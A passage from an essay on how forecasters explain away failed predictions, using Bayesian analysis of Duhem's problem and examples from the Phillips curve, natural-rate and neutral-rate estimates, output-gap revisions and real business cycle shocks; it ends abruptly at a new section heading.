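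The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this reasoning to Duhem's problem in 1979. His example was the Moon, which seemed to be very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the effect, and astronomers took this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected figure no longer matched. Astronomers hardly lost any confidence in Newton's theory. Instead, they gave up the auxiliary assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was slowing the Earth's rotation enough to make the Moon appear to speed up. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability (its probability before the result) of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. He calculated that the result lowered the probability of the theory only to 0.897, but lowered that of the assumption to 0.003.

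Newton's theory survived because rival theories couldn't explain the Moon's behaviour either. Dorling guessed that only about 2% of astronomers' belief in rival theories would have gone to ones that predicted such an effect. He at first thought Newton's theory survived because it started out more probable than the auxiliary, but Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reported that the starting probabilities matter much less than he had supposed. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory still falls only to 0.56 and the auxiliary drops to 0.067.

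The failed inflation forecast is harder to excuse, because anyone who thinks unemployment has little influence on inflation expected inflation to stay flat. Suppose this view gives flat inflation a probability of 0.8, whatever the natural rate is. If T is true, the chance of a miss is still 0.2, so the Bayes factor is 0.2/0.8, and the probability of T falls to 0.37 instead of 0.48. Dorling believed this is the usual situation in the social sciences, where it is easy to find plausible rivals that predict the result that contradicts a theory. His example was Marx's forecast that workers would get poorer, and he put the probability of rising living standards, averaged over the rival theories, at close to 1. That seems too high, since followers of Malthus had also expected wages to stay near subsistence, but his general point holds, and an excuse that was reasonable for Newton's followers may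 not be reasonable for an economist.

A failed forecast should occasionally even raise belief. Einstein and Wander de Haas devised an experiment to test whether magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside a material. The predicted effect appeared, but its size was off by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as support, because people who rejected the currents had no reason to expect such an effect. Quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

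### Strevens and his critics

Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), wanted to separate two effects that Dorling's calculation combines. A miss shows that T and A are not both true. It may also bear on T in other ways, for instance because T's rivals did or didn't expect it. Strevens isolated the part that comes only from learning "not both":

new probability of T = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) ÷ (1 − P(T) × P(A))

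For the inflation forecast this gives 0.28/0.58, or 0.48, the same as the table, because the three remaining possibilities all made a miss equally likely. For the Moon it gives 0.78 for Newton's theory and 0.13 for the auxiliary, which is much higher than Dorling's 0.003 for the auxiliary. The rest of Dorling's result comes from the rivals' failure. In Strevens's formula the prior probabilities do determine how the blame is divided. The odds on the core claim T are multiplied by 1 − P(A), so a miss reduces them most when the auxiliary was nearly certain.

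Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens had simplified the problem far more than he seemed to realize. A real outcome nearly always carries more information than "not both", and the extra information can outweigh the part Strevens isolated. Strevens answered that they had misunderstood him, because he was measuring one component of the change in belief, not approximating the whole. Both positions seem defensible, but someone deciding whether to trust a forecaster needs the whole change, so Dorling's method is better for that purpose. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a later comparison of the two methods, also favors Dorling's.

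### A run of excuses

Psychologists commonly treat resistance to disconfirmation as a flaw in human reasoning, but Gershman (2019) points out that it also led to the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. Explaining away a single failed forecast can be reasonable because the first excuse should lower belief only a little, but these reductions add up with each further excuse.

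Suppose the economist replaces the 5% estimate with a new one, gives it the same prior of 0.6, and misses again. The same thing then happens with a third auxiliary. Each miss has a Bayes factor on T of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so the probability of the core claim falls from 0.70 to 0.48 after the first miss, 0.27 after the second, and 0.13 after the third. Each excuse is as plausible as the first, but T can now be true only if all three auxiliaries were false, even though each was more likely true than false.

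It matters that the auxiliaries were separate. If the economist had forecast inflation in three regions on the same day, using the same 5% estimate for all three, one wrong number could explain every miss. T would then fall only to 0.48, because the chance that this estimate was wrong enters the calculation only once. A critic therefore has to count both the misses and the different things that must have gone wrong for the core claim to be true.

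### When a miss costs nothing

A hit raises belief by the same arithmetic. In the original example inflation had a 0.8 chance of rising if T was true and 0.5 if it was false, so a rise would have multiplied the odds on T by 1.6 and taken it to 0.79. Beforehand, the economist should have expected a hit with probability 0.71 and a miss with probability 0.29. Weighted by those chances, the two possible later beliefs average out to the starting point:

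0.71 × 0.79 + 0.29 × 0.48 = 0.70

This is true of any forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, calls it *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that title. If a miss would leave belief in T at 0.7, a hit must leave it there too for the average to be 0.7. So a forecaster who says a miss proves nothing can't claim any credit for a hit.

Yudkowsky's essay takes its main example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Anyone watching a single trial heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded convincing. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

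Forecasters seldom go as far as the witch-hunters, but they can get close. Suppose that, after a miss, the economist says the 5% estimate was always a rough guess, with a 0.1 probability of being right. With that prior, the miss lowers the probability of T only from 0.70 to 0.68. But a hit would have raised it only to 0.72, so anyone who accepts this defence should also ignore most of the economist's past successes.

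### Spreading bets

Another way to keep a forecast from being proved wrong is to use a model that allows every outcome. *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice*, a post on a statistics blog, shows the drawback with three dice that have 6, 12 and 60 sides. Somebody rolls one out of sight and reports a 5. All three dice can produce a 5, but the probability is 1/6 with the smallest die and 1/60 with the largest, so the report favours the smallest over the largest by ten to one. A model's probabilities must add up to 100%, so the more outcomes it allows, the less probable each one is on average.

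Many models contain numbers that the forecaster can adjust. To score such a model fairly, statisticians judge it as it stood before anyone tuned it. They use its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over every value those numbers might have taken, with each value weighted by its prior probability.

Two economists both believe the Phillips curve equation. The first fixes the natural rate at 5% and allows for some error. The second thinks every whole-number rate from 2% to 8% is equally likely, which spreads the forecast evenly over seven outcomes, from a fall of one point to a rise of two.

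| Change in inflation (points) | Natural rate fixed at 5% | Any natural rate from 2% to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0 | 15% | 14% |
| −1.0 | 2.5% | 14% |

If inflation stays flat, the second economist can match the result exactly by setting the natural rate to 4%. But 4% was one of seven possibilities, so the model gave that result a probability of only 14%, no higher than the first economist's model, which narrowly missed. A half-point rise in inflation would favor the fixed estimate by about four to one. A one-point fall would favor the second economist's model by nearly six to one, which is appropriate because someone who doesn't know the natural rate should forecast a wide range of possibilities.

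Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, applied the same method to Mercury's orbit. Costa modelled the shifts that Vulcan could have caused as a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds per century. General relativity predicted a shift of 43, and the measurement error was about 0.5. The observed shift of 43 favours relativity by about 400 to one, before counting the failed searches for Vulcan.

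The ratio of 400 depends on the width of the curve. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020), a technical review, notes that the penalty for complexity always depends on the chosen prior. Costa calls a width of 20 generous to Vulcan, but a width of 43 is more generous and cuts the ratio to about 140. A width of 1,000 raises it to about 2,000. The ratio strongly favors relativity at all three widths, so the choice doesn't change the conclusion here. Costa then adds the failed searches, which raises the ratio to more than 10¹⁷. That figure deserves less trust because it treats decades of looking for a planet as one measurement of the total pull on Mercury, accurate to 5 seconds of arc, and nobody could have measured the pull of faint dust that way.

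### Who chooses the numbers?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks this approach only redescribes Duhem's problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem", in which the student knows the answer and has to find probabilities that lead to it. If Dorling had given the auxiliary hypothesis the probabilities he gave the theory, the failed prediction would have counted mainly against the theory. He chose his figures more than a century after the event, and he admitted that he could only guess how astronomers would have bet.

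She is right that someone who picks every number after the event can protect any theory. But Dorling's own check shows that swapping the two priors isn't enough to reverse the result. Reversing it also requires changing the numbers for how well the rival theories explain the outcome. Those are harder to invent, because other people hold the rival theories and can say what they expected.

The priors are easier to abuse. The usual remedy is to make forecasters state them beforehand, but even an ordinary forecast limits what they can be. In the simple example, where inflation has an even chance of rising if anything is wrong, an economist who announces a 95% chance of a rise must give a probability of 0.9 to T and A both being true, so neither can have a prior below 0.9. If both priors are 0.95, a miss lowers the probability of the core claim to 0.49. The economist can't say afterwards that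 the estimate of the natural rate was shaky without admitting that the 95% was wrong.

Stating priors doesn't stop dogmatism. Someone who starts with T at 0.999 and each auxiliary at 0.9 will still have T at 0.99 after one miss, but at 0.5 after three misses that each involve a new auxiliary. Only a person who starts with T at exactly 1 never moves, and by stating that prior they have said in advance that no evidence will change their mind.

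The chance of a miss if the core claim is false is harder to state, because "false" covers every alternative, including theories that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon said that estimating it would require predicting the future history of science. He suggested comparing two named theories instead, so that this number cancels out. That often works well enough for forecasts, since the practical choice is usually between two forecasters.

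Mayo would rather test the auxiliary separately, without asking how strongly anyone believes the theory. When one set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction, Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. His known belief in Einstein's theory only made his opponents more suspicious. A detailed analysis of the photographs justified his explanation by showing that the mirror was at fault. Bayesians can accept Mayo's advice, because such a test gives them a better-founded probability for the auxiliary. An economist who blames the natural rate for a failed inflation forecast could look for similar evidence in job vacancies, which can be assessed independently of the forecast.

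## Hidden equilibrium levels that are re-estimated after each miss

After the failed inflation forecast, the economist moved u* from 5% to 4%, the only value that removed the whole error. Most professional forecasters would attribute only part of a single year's miss to a lower u* and the rest to chance. Many divide the miss with the Kalman filter, which NASA used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. In navigation, the filter combines a calculated position with an instrument reading, weighting each by how far it can be trusted. No instrument measures u*, so economists use inflation as the reading.

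### Dividing a miss between u* and noise

To use the filter, the economist adds random noise to the one-line equation:

change in inflation = −0.5 × (u − u*) + noise

The economist also chooses two numbers before the outturn arrives. One is the variance of u*, which expresses how unsure the economist is about the 5% estimate. A variance of 1 means that u* very probably lies between 3% and 7%. The other is the variance of the noise, which expresses how much inflation moves for reasons that have nothing to do with unemployment. Suppose it is 0.375. The calculation then has three steps:

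1. Unemployment is 4%, so the forecast is a rise in inflation of 0.5 points. Inflation stays flat, and the surprise is −0.5.
2. The gain is the number of points by which u* moves for each point of surprise. It equals 0.5 × (variance of u*) ÷ (0.25 × variance of u* + variance of noise), which here is 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 0.8.
3. The new estimate of u* is 5.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5), or 4.6%.

With u* at 4.6%, the equation would have given a rise of 0.3 points. The lower natural rate therefore accounts for 0.2 points of the miss, and noise for the other 0.3. Different assumptions about the noise give very different answers, even though the data and the starting estimate are the same:

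| Variance of noise | Gain | New u* | Share of the miss put down to u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 4.5% | 50% |
| 0.375 | 0.8 | 4.6% | 40% |
| 2.25 | 0.2 | 4.9% | 10% |

The top row is the original rescue, so the economist who moved u* all the way to 4% in effect assumed that inflation contains no noise. The variance of u* matters just as much. If the economist had been nearly sure of the 5% estimate, with a variance of 0.1, the same miss would have lowered it only to 4.94%.

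Fixing both variances in advance makes the theory easier to test, because the variances also imply how large the surprises should be. With these numbers, a surprise of more than about 1.5 points should come only one year in twenty. But economists usually have to estimate the variances from a few decades of noisy data, which often can't show how fast u* moves, and some choose the variance of u* by judgement. An economist who raises that variance after a miss can attribute more of the miss to a change in u*.

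Suppose unemployment stays at 4% for several years, inflation stays flat, and the economist allows for enough drift in u* each year to keep its variance at 1. The estimate goes from 5.0% to 4.6%, 4.36%, 4.22% and 4.13%. It would follow the same path whether the natural rate were really 4% or unemployment had no effect on inflation. One warning sign is that the surprises (−0.5, −0.3, −0.18, −0.11) all have the same sign, because in a correct model one surprise would not help predict the next. With this much noise, though, it could take decades to be sure.

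### The missing inflation of the 1990s

In 1994 nearly every forecaster expected American inflation to speed up if unemployment fell below 6%. Unemployment then stayed below 6% for almost four years, and below 5% for the last of them, while inflation slowed (Gordon 1998, *Foundations of the Goldilocks Economy*). Gordon defended the Phillips curve, partly by pointing to supply shocks and partly by lowering his estimate of u*, often called the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment). In his estimates, it fell by a full point between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Two years earlier, in *The Time-Varying NAIRU and its Implications for Economic Policy* (Gordon 1996), he had found that it stayed between 5.7% and 6.4% for forty years when estimated with one broad measure of inflation. The choice of price index may explain part of the difference.

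Gordon's 1996 paper also rejected a claim that nobody could locate u* to within three points. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, set out the case for a range about that wide. Their simplest equation, for annual American data from 1962 to 1995, was

change in inflation = 2.73 − 0.44 × last year's unemployment

Inflation holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at an unemployment rate of 6.2%. To see how far off this kind of estimate could be, they tested a range of values for u* and kept every value that the data did not reject at the 5% level. They used quarterly data and a fuller model that allowed for food and energy prices and let u* change over time. For the broadest measure of inflation, the remaining values ran from 4.3% to 7.3%. The narrowest range among their main estimates for 1994 was 4.8% to 6.6%. *How Precise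 are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?* (Staiger, Stock and Watson, 1996), an earlier paper, had found similar imprecision whether u* was treated as a constant, a slow trend or a random walk.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers had reasoned, like the economist in the one-line example, that since inflation was steady with unemployment near 5.6%, u* was probably between 5.5% and 5.7%. Staiger and colleagues replied that inflation had changed by no more than 0.3 points in nine of the years between 1963 and 1995, and that unemployment in the year before each of these ranged from 3.8% to 7.5%. Someone reasoning as the Council did would have put u* at 3.8% in 1968.

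They could estimate the slope much more precisely than u*. In one of their main equations, cutting unemployment from 5.5% to 4.5% raised inflation by 0.9 percentage points over the following year, and chance was very unlikely to explain the relationship. They then imagined three forecasters who assumed natural rates of 4.5%, 5.5% and 6.5% respectively and re-estimated the rest of the equation each quarter from 1984 to 1994. The three forecasters would have been almost equally accurate.

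So the core claim had some support in that period whatever u* was, which counts in favour of economists who kept it. But because u* is estimated so imprecisely, a forecaster can shift it by a point after a miss without contradicting the data. Forecasters may also be tempted to pick whichever estimate suits them. Staiger and colleagues tried hundreds of versions of their equations, and a handful gave very narrow ranges, but they said they would hesitate to rely on those.

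### Can anyone predict where u* will go?

In his 2013 paper *The Natural Rate Hypothesis*, the economist Roger Farmer argues that economists should replace the natural rate with a theory based on investors' beliefs. He tests the hypothesis using averages over whole decades. People may misjudge inflation in a particular year, but over ten years their mistakes should roughly cancel, so average unemployment should be close to the natural rate. If that rate is constant, a chart of average inflation against average unemployment should be a vertical line, but it isn't. Defenders can answer that the natural rate changed from decade to decade. Farmer objects, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Lunchtime Must-Read* (2014), that no theory explains in advance how it will change. Without such a theory, he says, the hypothesis is "closer to religion than science".

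The Congressional Research Service's *A Changing Natural Rate of Unemployment* finds no theoretical problem with a natural rate that changes, but notes that economists have failed to predict when it would change, which invites the charge of "post hoc rationalization".

Farmer's complaint fairly describes most forecasts, but it is too strong as a claim about what is possible. An ageing workforce is one possible reason for a lower u*, and economists can project the age of the workforce years ahead. If the ageing of the baby boomers lowered u*, the natural rate should have been steadier among groups whose make-up changed less. Staiger and colleagues repeated their analysis for married men and for men aged 25 to 55, and usually could not reject a constant natural rate for either group. That fits the demographic explanation, but the ranges are so wide that failing to reject a constant rate is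 only weak evidence that the rate was constant.

### What forecasters could know at the time

Potential output is the equivalent of u* for production, the level the economy can supposedly sustain without rising inflation. The output gap is actual output minus potential, usually as a percentage of potential. Economists estimate potential by smoothing past output to get a trend, by using a Kalman filter with output and inflation together, or by combining the workers, machinery and productivity available at normal levels of use.

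An estimate of the output gap for 1975 made in 1975 can differ from one made in 2000 because statisticians revise the output figures, economists re-estimate their models, and later data help to show whether a slump was a dip below the trend or a change in the trend. To measure these differences, Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, applied eight standard methods to the American output figures available in each quarter from 1965 to 1997. They compared each real-time estimate with the one that the same method gave using data published in 2000.

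The revisions were about as large as the gaps. With five of the eight methods, the real-time estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, so it showed spare capacity when the later estimate showed overheating, or the reverse. For one quarter of 1975, a straight-line trend indicated a severe slump at the time, but by 2000 the same method put output in that quarter at about its potential. Most of the revision came from the difficulty of locating a trend at the end of a series, before later data exist, and less came from corrections to the published data. Adding inflation to the model, as in the Phillips curve, did not make the estimates more reliable. The official estimates were no better. For the 1980s and early 1990s, the typical revision to the gap estimated by staff at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, was 2.8 points, while the typical gap was 2.4 points.

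These were simple methods applied mechanically, and an estimate made with hindsight isn't necessarily correct. But the results mean that a forecaster who blames a miss on a bad estimate of potential output will often be right. They also mean that a chart showing past inflation closely following the output gap may prove little if it uses today's estimates, because those may already reflect the inflation that followed. To judge a forecast, one needs the estimate the forecaster had at the time.

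### Potential output after 2008

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the American economy to produce about 13% more in 2017 than it did. Output never returned to its old path after the financial crisis, and the CBO repeatedly lowered its estimate of potential output. By 2017 the gap between actual and potential output had closed because the estimate had come down to meet actual output. The revisions were correct if potential really had fallen, but if demand was still too weak, they hid a shortfall that Coibion and colleagues put at about $1.2 trillion a year.

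Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, tested such revisions without knowing the true level of potential. They used events that other researchers had already identified and dated. Some of these, such as unexpected changes in interest rates or military spending, affect output for only a few years, so they should not change potential. Others, such as productivity improvements and tax changes, have lasting effects, so estimates of potential should reflect them immediately. They tracked how estimates from the Fed, the CBO and two international organisations covering many countries responded to both kinds of event.

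The estimates moved in the same direction as output after both kinds of event. They absorbed part of the temporary changes and took about two years to catch up with the lasting ones. A formula that smooths past output gave almost the same responses. A string of downward revisions to potential is therefore evidence that output has been low for some time, but it provides very little evidence about whether output will stay low.

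In a comment published with the article, Serena Ng showed that this can happen without carelessness, because a long enough slump is hard to tell from a permanent loss. She simulated an economy in which temporary shocks faded slowly but had no lasting effect. A standard smoothing formula still put about 40% of such a shock into the trend ten years later.

Coibion and colleagues prefer a method that separates lasting from temporary shocks by looking at output and unemployment together. It put output more than 5% below potential in early 2017. Ramey (2018) found the criticism of the official estimates convincing, but calculated the natural rate of unemployment that this alternative implied. By a common rule of thumb, each point of unemployment above the natural rate goes with output 2% below potential. Extending the estimates to mid-2018, when unemployment was 3.9%, gave a natural rate of 0.6%,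 lower than any unemployment rate the country has ever recorded. The CBO's figures implied about 4.2%. The alternative method produced such a low rate because it assumed long-run growth of 3.1% a year, faster than the economy had grown over the previous thirty years.

Her check is useful for any hidden variable, because a value that looks reasonable in one equation can be absurd in another. A looser estimate can also serve political purposes. In the discussion of the paper, the economist Olivier Blanchard recalled that Greece's output gap looked small before its debt crisis. Officials later revised it to a large positive number, which implied that Greece had been producing far above its potential and made the collapse that followed look less severe.

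### The Fed's estimates of u* from 2015 to 2024

Fed officials regularly publish their individual projections of the longer-run unemployment rate, and the median serves as a semi-official estimate of u*. The table shows this median alongside the unemployment rate as first reported and core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices.

| December | Unemployment | Core consumer price inflation | Fed officials' median u* |
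|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 2016 | 4.7% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 2017 | 4.1% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 2019 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 2020 | 6.7% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 3.9% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Until 2019 the officials revised their estimates much as an economist with a Kalman filter would. Unemployment fell by 1.5 points, inflation hardly moved, and their median estimate fell by 0.8 points. Farmer wrote in a column for interest.co.nz that when inflation fails to appear, central bankers "simply conclude that the NAIRU must have fallen". All four revisions were downward. If each estimate had used everything the officials knew, the next change should have been about as likely to be up as down. Four cuts in a row would still happen by chance one time in sixteen, so the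 pattern is only a reason for suspicion.

In 2021, core inflation rose by 3.9 points while unemployment averaged about 5.4%. The one-line equation would have put the natural rate, u*, at 13%, but the officials lowered their median estimate slightly and blamed shortages and other disruptions from the pandemic. Taken together, their two responses seem able to explain any outcome, since they revised u* after small misses in one direction but barely changed it after a much larger miss in the other.

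But shipping delays, factory stoppages and energy prices were separate evidence of the disruptions. The later path of inflation was also evidence against a much higher natural rate. If u* had been even 6%, unemployment of around 3.6% should have pushed inflation up by more than a point a year. Instead, core inflation fell from 5.7% to 3.2% in two years. The officials' 4% estimate doesn't account for that fall either, since unemployment was below 4% for most of that time, so the disruptions and their end have to explain both the rise and the fall.

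### Neutral interest rates and trend inflation

The neutral interest rate, or r*, is the inflation-adjusted rate at which a central bank neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down. Economists usually infer it from a three-equation model in which output depends on the gap between the actual interest rate and r*, inflation depends on output, and r* moves by a random step each period. If output is stronger than expected given the actual interest rate, the estimate of r* rises.

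In 2023 the Fed raised its interest rate above 5%, the highest in more than twenty years, and many forecasters expected a recession, but the economy kept growing. During 2024, Fed officials' median estimate of the longer-run interest rate rose from 2.5% to 3%. The revision may have been correct, but a forecaster could also use it to keep claiming that high interest rates slow the economy, whatever the size of the effect.

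Estimates of r*, the neutral rate, can easily follow the actual interest rate, as a recent study of Brazil shows. In *Tracking Brazil's Real Neutral Rate*, Santos (2026) tried the three-equation model but gave it no weight because it failed its stability checks and reduced to a trend of the actual rate. The remaining methods, based largely on recent interest rates and bond prices, put the neutral rate at 9.48% in May 2026. The actual rate after expected inflation was 10.04%, so policy counted as neutral. Policy was extremely tight by the standard of the central bank's June 2024 estimates, which were about 5%. Santos warns that the 9.48% is a short-to-medium-term indicator, not a long-run equilibrium. Without that warning, it would be easy to use the figure to excuse a failed forecast that high interest rates would slow the economy.

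Central bankers can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate r*. In *The end of the road*, a July 2025 speech, the Bank of England's Alan Taylor said that a policymaker can decide meeting by meeting but can never entirely avoid the question of where interest rates will settle. Someone who raises rates "until inflation is under control" has an r* in mind, and it's better to write the number down.

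Trend inflation, the part of inflation that will persist, raises the same difficulty. In most models it moves by random steps, so economists can explain a rise only as an unpredictable shock. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) replaces the random steps with a function of 122 published indicators, such as employment, credit and interest rates. A neural network learns this function from past data. The indicators then completely determine the trend, so nobody can move it to explain away a missed forecast without changing the function or the data.

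Montes-Galdón tested the model by re-estimating it every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only data up to that month. In early 2021 professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2% over the following year and one version of the model forecast nearly 4%, but actual inflation was 7.3%. Over the whole period the model beat two standard alternatives, but did only about as well as a simple equation that forecasts inflation from its own past. Two versions of the network also produced different explanations for the rise in the trend, mainly output and jobs in one and money and credit in the other. The paper appeared after the surge, so knowledge of what had happened may have influenced the model's design, and its forecasts for the next surge will be a better test.

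### When good policy hides the relationship

The best defence of the Phillips curve is that a competent central bank would make it disappear from the data. In a house with a perfect thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days, but the indoor temperature never changes. A visitor who compares fuel use with indoor temperature will find no connection and may conclude that furnaces don't heat houses.

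The same thing can happen in the inflation equation. Suppose that the slope really is −0.5, that u* is constant, and that outside events would push inflation up or down by an amount s:

change in inflation = −0.5 × (u − u*) + s

If the central bank can predict s and steer unemployment, it can set u equal to u* + 2s. The two terms then cancel, so inflation never changes, however much unemployment moves. An economist who compares inflation changes with unemployment will estimate a slope of zero. If the central bank makes random errors in steering unemployment, the data will reveal part of the relationship. When those errors are typically as large as s, the economist will estimate a slope of −0.1, a fifth of the true value.

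The estimated slope can even have the wrong sign. A central bank that worries about jobs may offset only half of each shock by setting u equal to u* + s. Inflation then changes by 0.5 × s, so it rises in the years when unemployment is above u*. The economist would estimate a slope of +0.5, even though higher unemployment lowers inflation in this economy, as in the theory.

Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, cites Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro for the modern version of this argument. By this reasoning, the flat curve of recent decades may reflect better policy rather than a weaker link. Vansteenberghe adds that to estimate the slope from national data, economists must assume something about how the central bank behaves, and to estimate that behavior, they must assume something about the slope.

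The defence is sound, but on its own it would let an economist keep the Phillips curve whatever national data showed. It needs evidence that the central bank offset the pressure, which is easier to believe for some periods than for others. The Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero in December 2008, leaving little room for further cuts, and unemployment reached 10% in 2009. With a slope of −0.5 and a natural rate of 5%, inflation should have been falling by as much as 2.5 points a year. Core inflation fell from 1.8% at the end of 2009 to 0.8% a year later, but it was back at 2.2% by the end of 2011, with unemployment still at 8.5%. The Fed was buying bonds to support the economy, but with unemployment that high it had plainly not offset the slump. Economists who attribute the flat curve to good policy need another explanation for those years, such as firmly held expectations of 2% inflation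 or a smaller slope.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the missed forecast

Regional data can avoid the thermostat problem because the Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country and can't offset a boom in Texas while Ohio is in a slump. If low unemployment raises inflation, prices should rise faster in Texas than in Ohio. Jonathon Hazell and colleagues compared American states this way and found a small effect. Vansteenberghe cautions that economists need a further model to infer the national slope from differences between states. The comparison also can't determine the level of u*, because a change in the natural rate that affects every state equally cancels out when states are compared.

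Another approach is to look at what happens after the central bank changes interest rates unexpectedly. If it raises them for reasons unrelated to current inflation, unemployment should go up and inflation should come down. It is hard to show that a change really was unrelated, since central banks rarely change interest rates for no reason.

To test a new value of u*, a forecaster needs evidence other than inflation that the labour market is tight or slack. Blanchard suggested the number of vacancies per unemployed person, the share of people in the labour force, and the number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs. American unemployment was about 3.6% in both 2019 and the spring of 2022, but there were roughly 1.2 vacancies per unemployed person in 2019 and about two in 2022. Employers were having much more trouble finding workers at the same unemployment rate, which was a reason,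 independent of inflation, to think that u* had risen, at least for a while.

Vacancies also gave economists something definite to disagree about. In July 2022 Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller of the Fed argued that vacancies could fall a long way with only a small rise in unemployment. Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers replied that this had never happened before and that unemployment would probably have to rise substantially. By the end of 2024 vacancies had fallen by more than a third, and unemployment was 4.1%.

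## Unobservable shocks and models that fit too much

After a failed forecast, an economist who does not want to revise an estimate of the natural rate can blame a shock instead. Several influential models in economics and finance depend on shocks or risks that nobody has observed separately from the effects they are supposed to explain.

### How a residual became a cause

Economists who want to know why output grows usually start by subtracting the part that comes from extra labour and machinery. The remainder is the residual, A:

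growth of A = growth of output − growth of inputs

Suppose output falls by 2% in a recession, hours worked fall by 1.5%, and the stock of machinery stays the same. Labour typically gets a weight of two-thirds and machinery one-third, so inputs fall by 1%, and A, the residual, falls by the remaining 1%. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called this residual the "measure of our ignorance".

In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published a "real business cycle" model, in which changes in technology, A, cause booms and recessions. When technology improves, working and investing pay better, so people do more of both. When it gets worse, they do less, causing a recession. Prescott estimated in 1986 that technology shocks accounted for more than half of the ups and downs in the post-war American economy.

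The residual also contains every mistake in measuring the inputs. If the firms in the example ran their machines for 3% fewer hours because customers were buying less, total inputs fell by 2%, the same as output, and technology didn't change. An economist who overlooked the idle machines would mistake the fall in demand for a decline in technology.

The Solow residual, a common measure of technology shocks, seems to reflect more than technology. Robert Hall found that it rises with military spending, and Charles Evans found that money and interest rates help to predict it, although none of these should change technology. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball later corrected the residual for how intensively firms use their machines and staff. In their corrected series, better technology at first reduced hours worked, whereas the basic real business cycle model predicts an increase.

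The model did rule some things out, even though its shock could fit any path of output. Once Kydland and Prescott had set the size of the shocks to match the swings in output, the model correctly implied that investment swings more than output and consumption less. Its defenders could point to these as predictions they had not built in. But the model also implied that hours and output per hour rise and fall together almost perfectly, and in American data they are close to unrelated. Lawrence Christiano and Martin Eichenbaum responded in 1992 by adding changes in government spending, which statisticians can measure.

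### Romer's attack and the replies

The best-known attack on such shocks is *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), by the growth theorist Paul Romer. He renamed the residual "phlogiston", after the substance early chemists thought escaped from burning objects. He objected that nobody had found evidence of sudden losses of technology in individual firms or industries, or could say sensibly what such a loss would be. One of his correspondents once asked Prescott, during a student's oral exam, what these technology shocks were. After an awkward silence, Prescott answered, "They're that traffic out there."

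Later models, known as dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, added shocks to wages, prices, investors' appetite for risk and people's desire for leisure. Romer gave these shocks names such as the troll, the gremlin, aether and caloric. Critics complained that one leading model, by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, needed implausibly large shocks to wages and prices. The modellers replied that the wage and price shocks could be much smaller if the model also included shocks to the desire for leisure. Romer saw this as replacing one imaginary force with another.

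Romer's main evidence came from the early 1980s. After Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979, the inflation-adjusted interest rate rose from about zero to about 5%. Two recessions followed, unemployment reached 10.8%, and inflation fell sharply. Yet when Smets and Wouters fitted their model to data that included those years, they attributed only a small fraction of the movements in output and inflation to monetary policy shocks. Romer thought the Volcker years made it absurd to doubt that monetary policy matters.

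That part of his case is weaker than it sounds. In these models, a monetary policy shock is only a departure from the central bank's usual rule. A bank that always followed its rule would produce no shocks, however strongly its interest rates affected the economy. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans had also built a DSGE model to match the observed effects of unexpected interest rate changes, and in their model monetary policy clearly affects output. Smets and Wouters could also point out that their own model forecast about as well as purely statistical models.

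Romer also reports two general defences: Milton Friedman's view that important theories have unrealistic assumptions, and the saying that all models are false. Neither helps much, because both could be used to defend a bad model as easily as a good one. Romer's argument about the shocks is stronger. There are so many that modellers can't tell from the data how much each one contributed, so they have to supply assumptions. He quotes Olivier Blanchard, who wrote that the resulting estimates often reflect the researcher's prior beliefs more than the data.

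A defender can do better by saying what the shock was. Gary Hansen and Prescott suggested in 1993 that new laws and regulations could act like a loss of technology. Researchers can check this by finding out which rules changed and whether output fell first in the industries those rules covered.

### Fama's joint hypothesis problem

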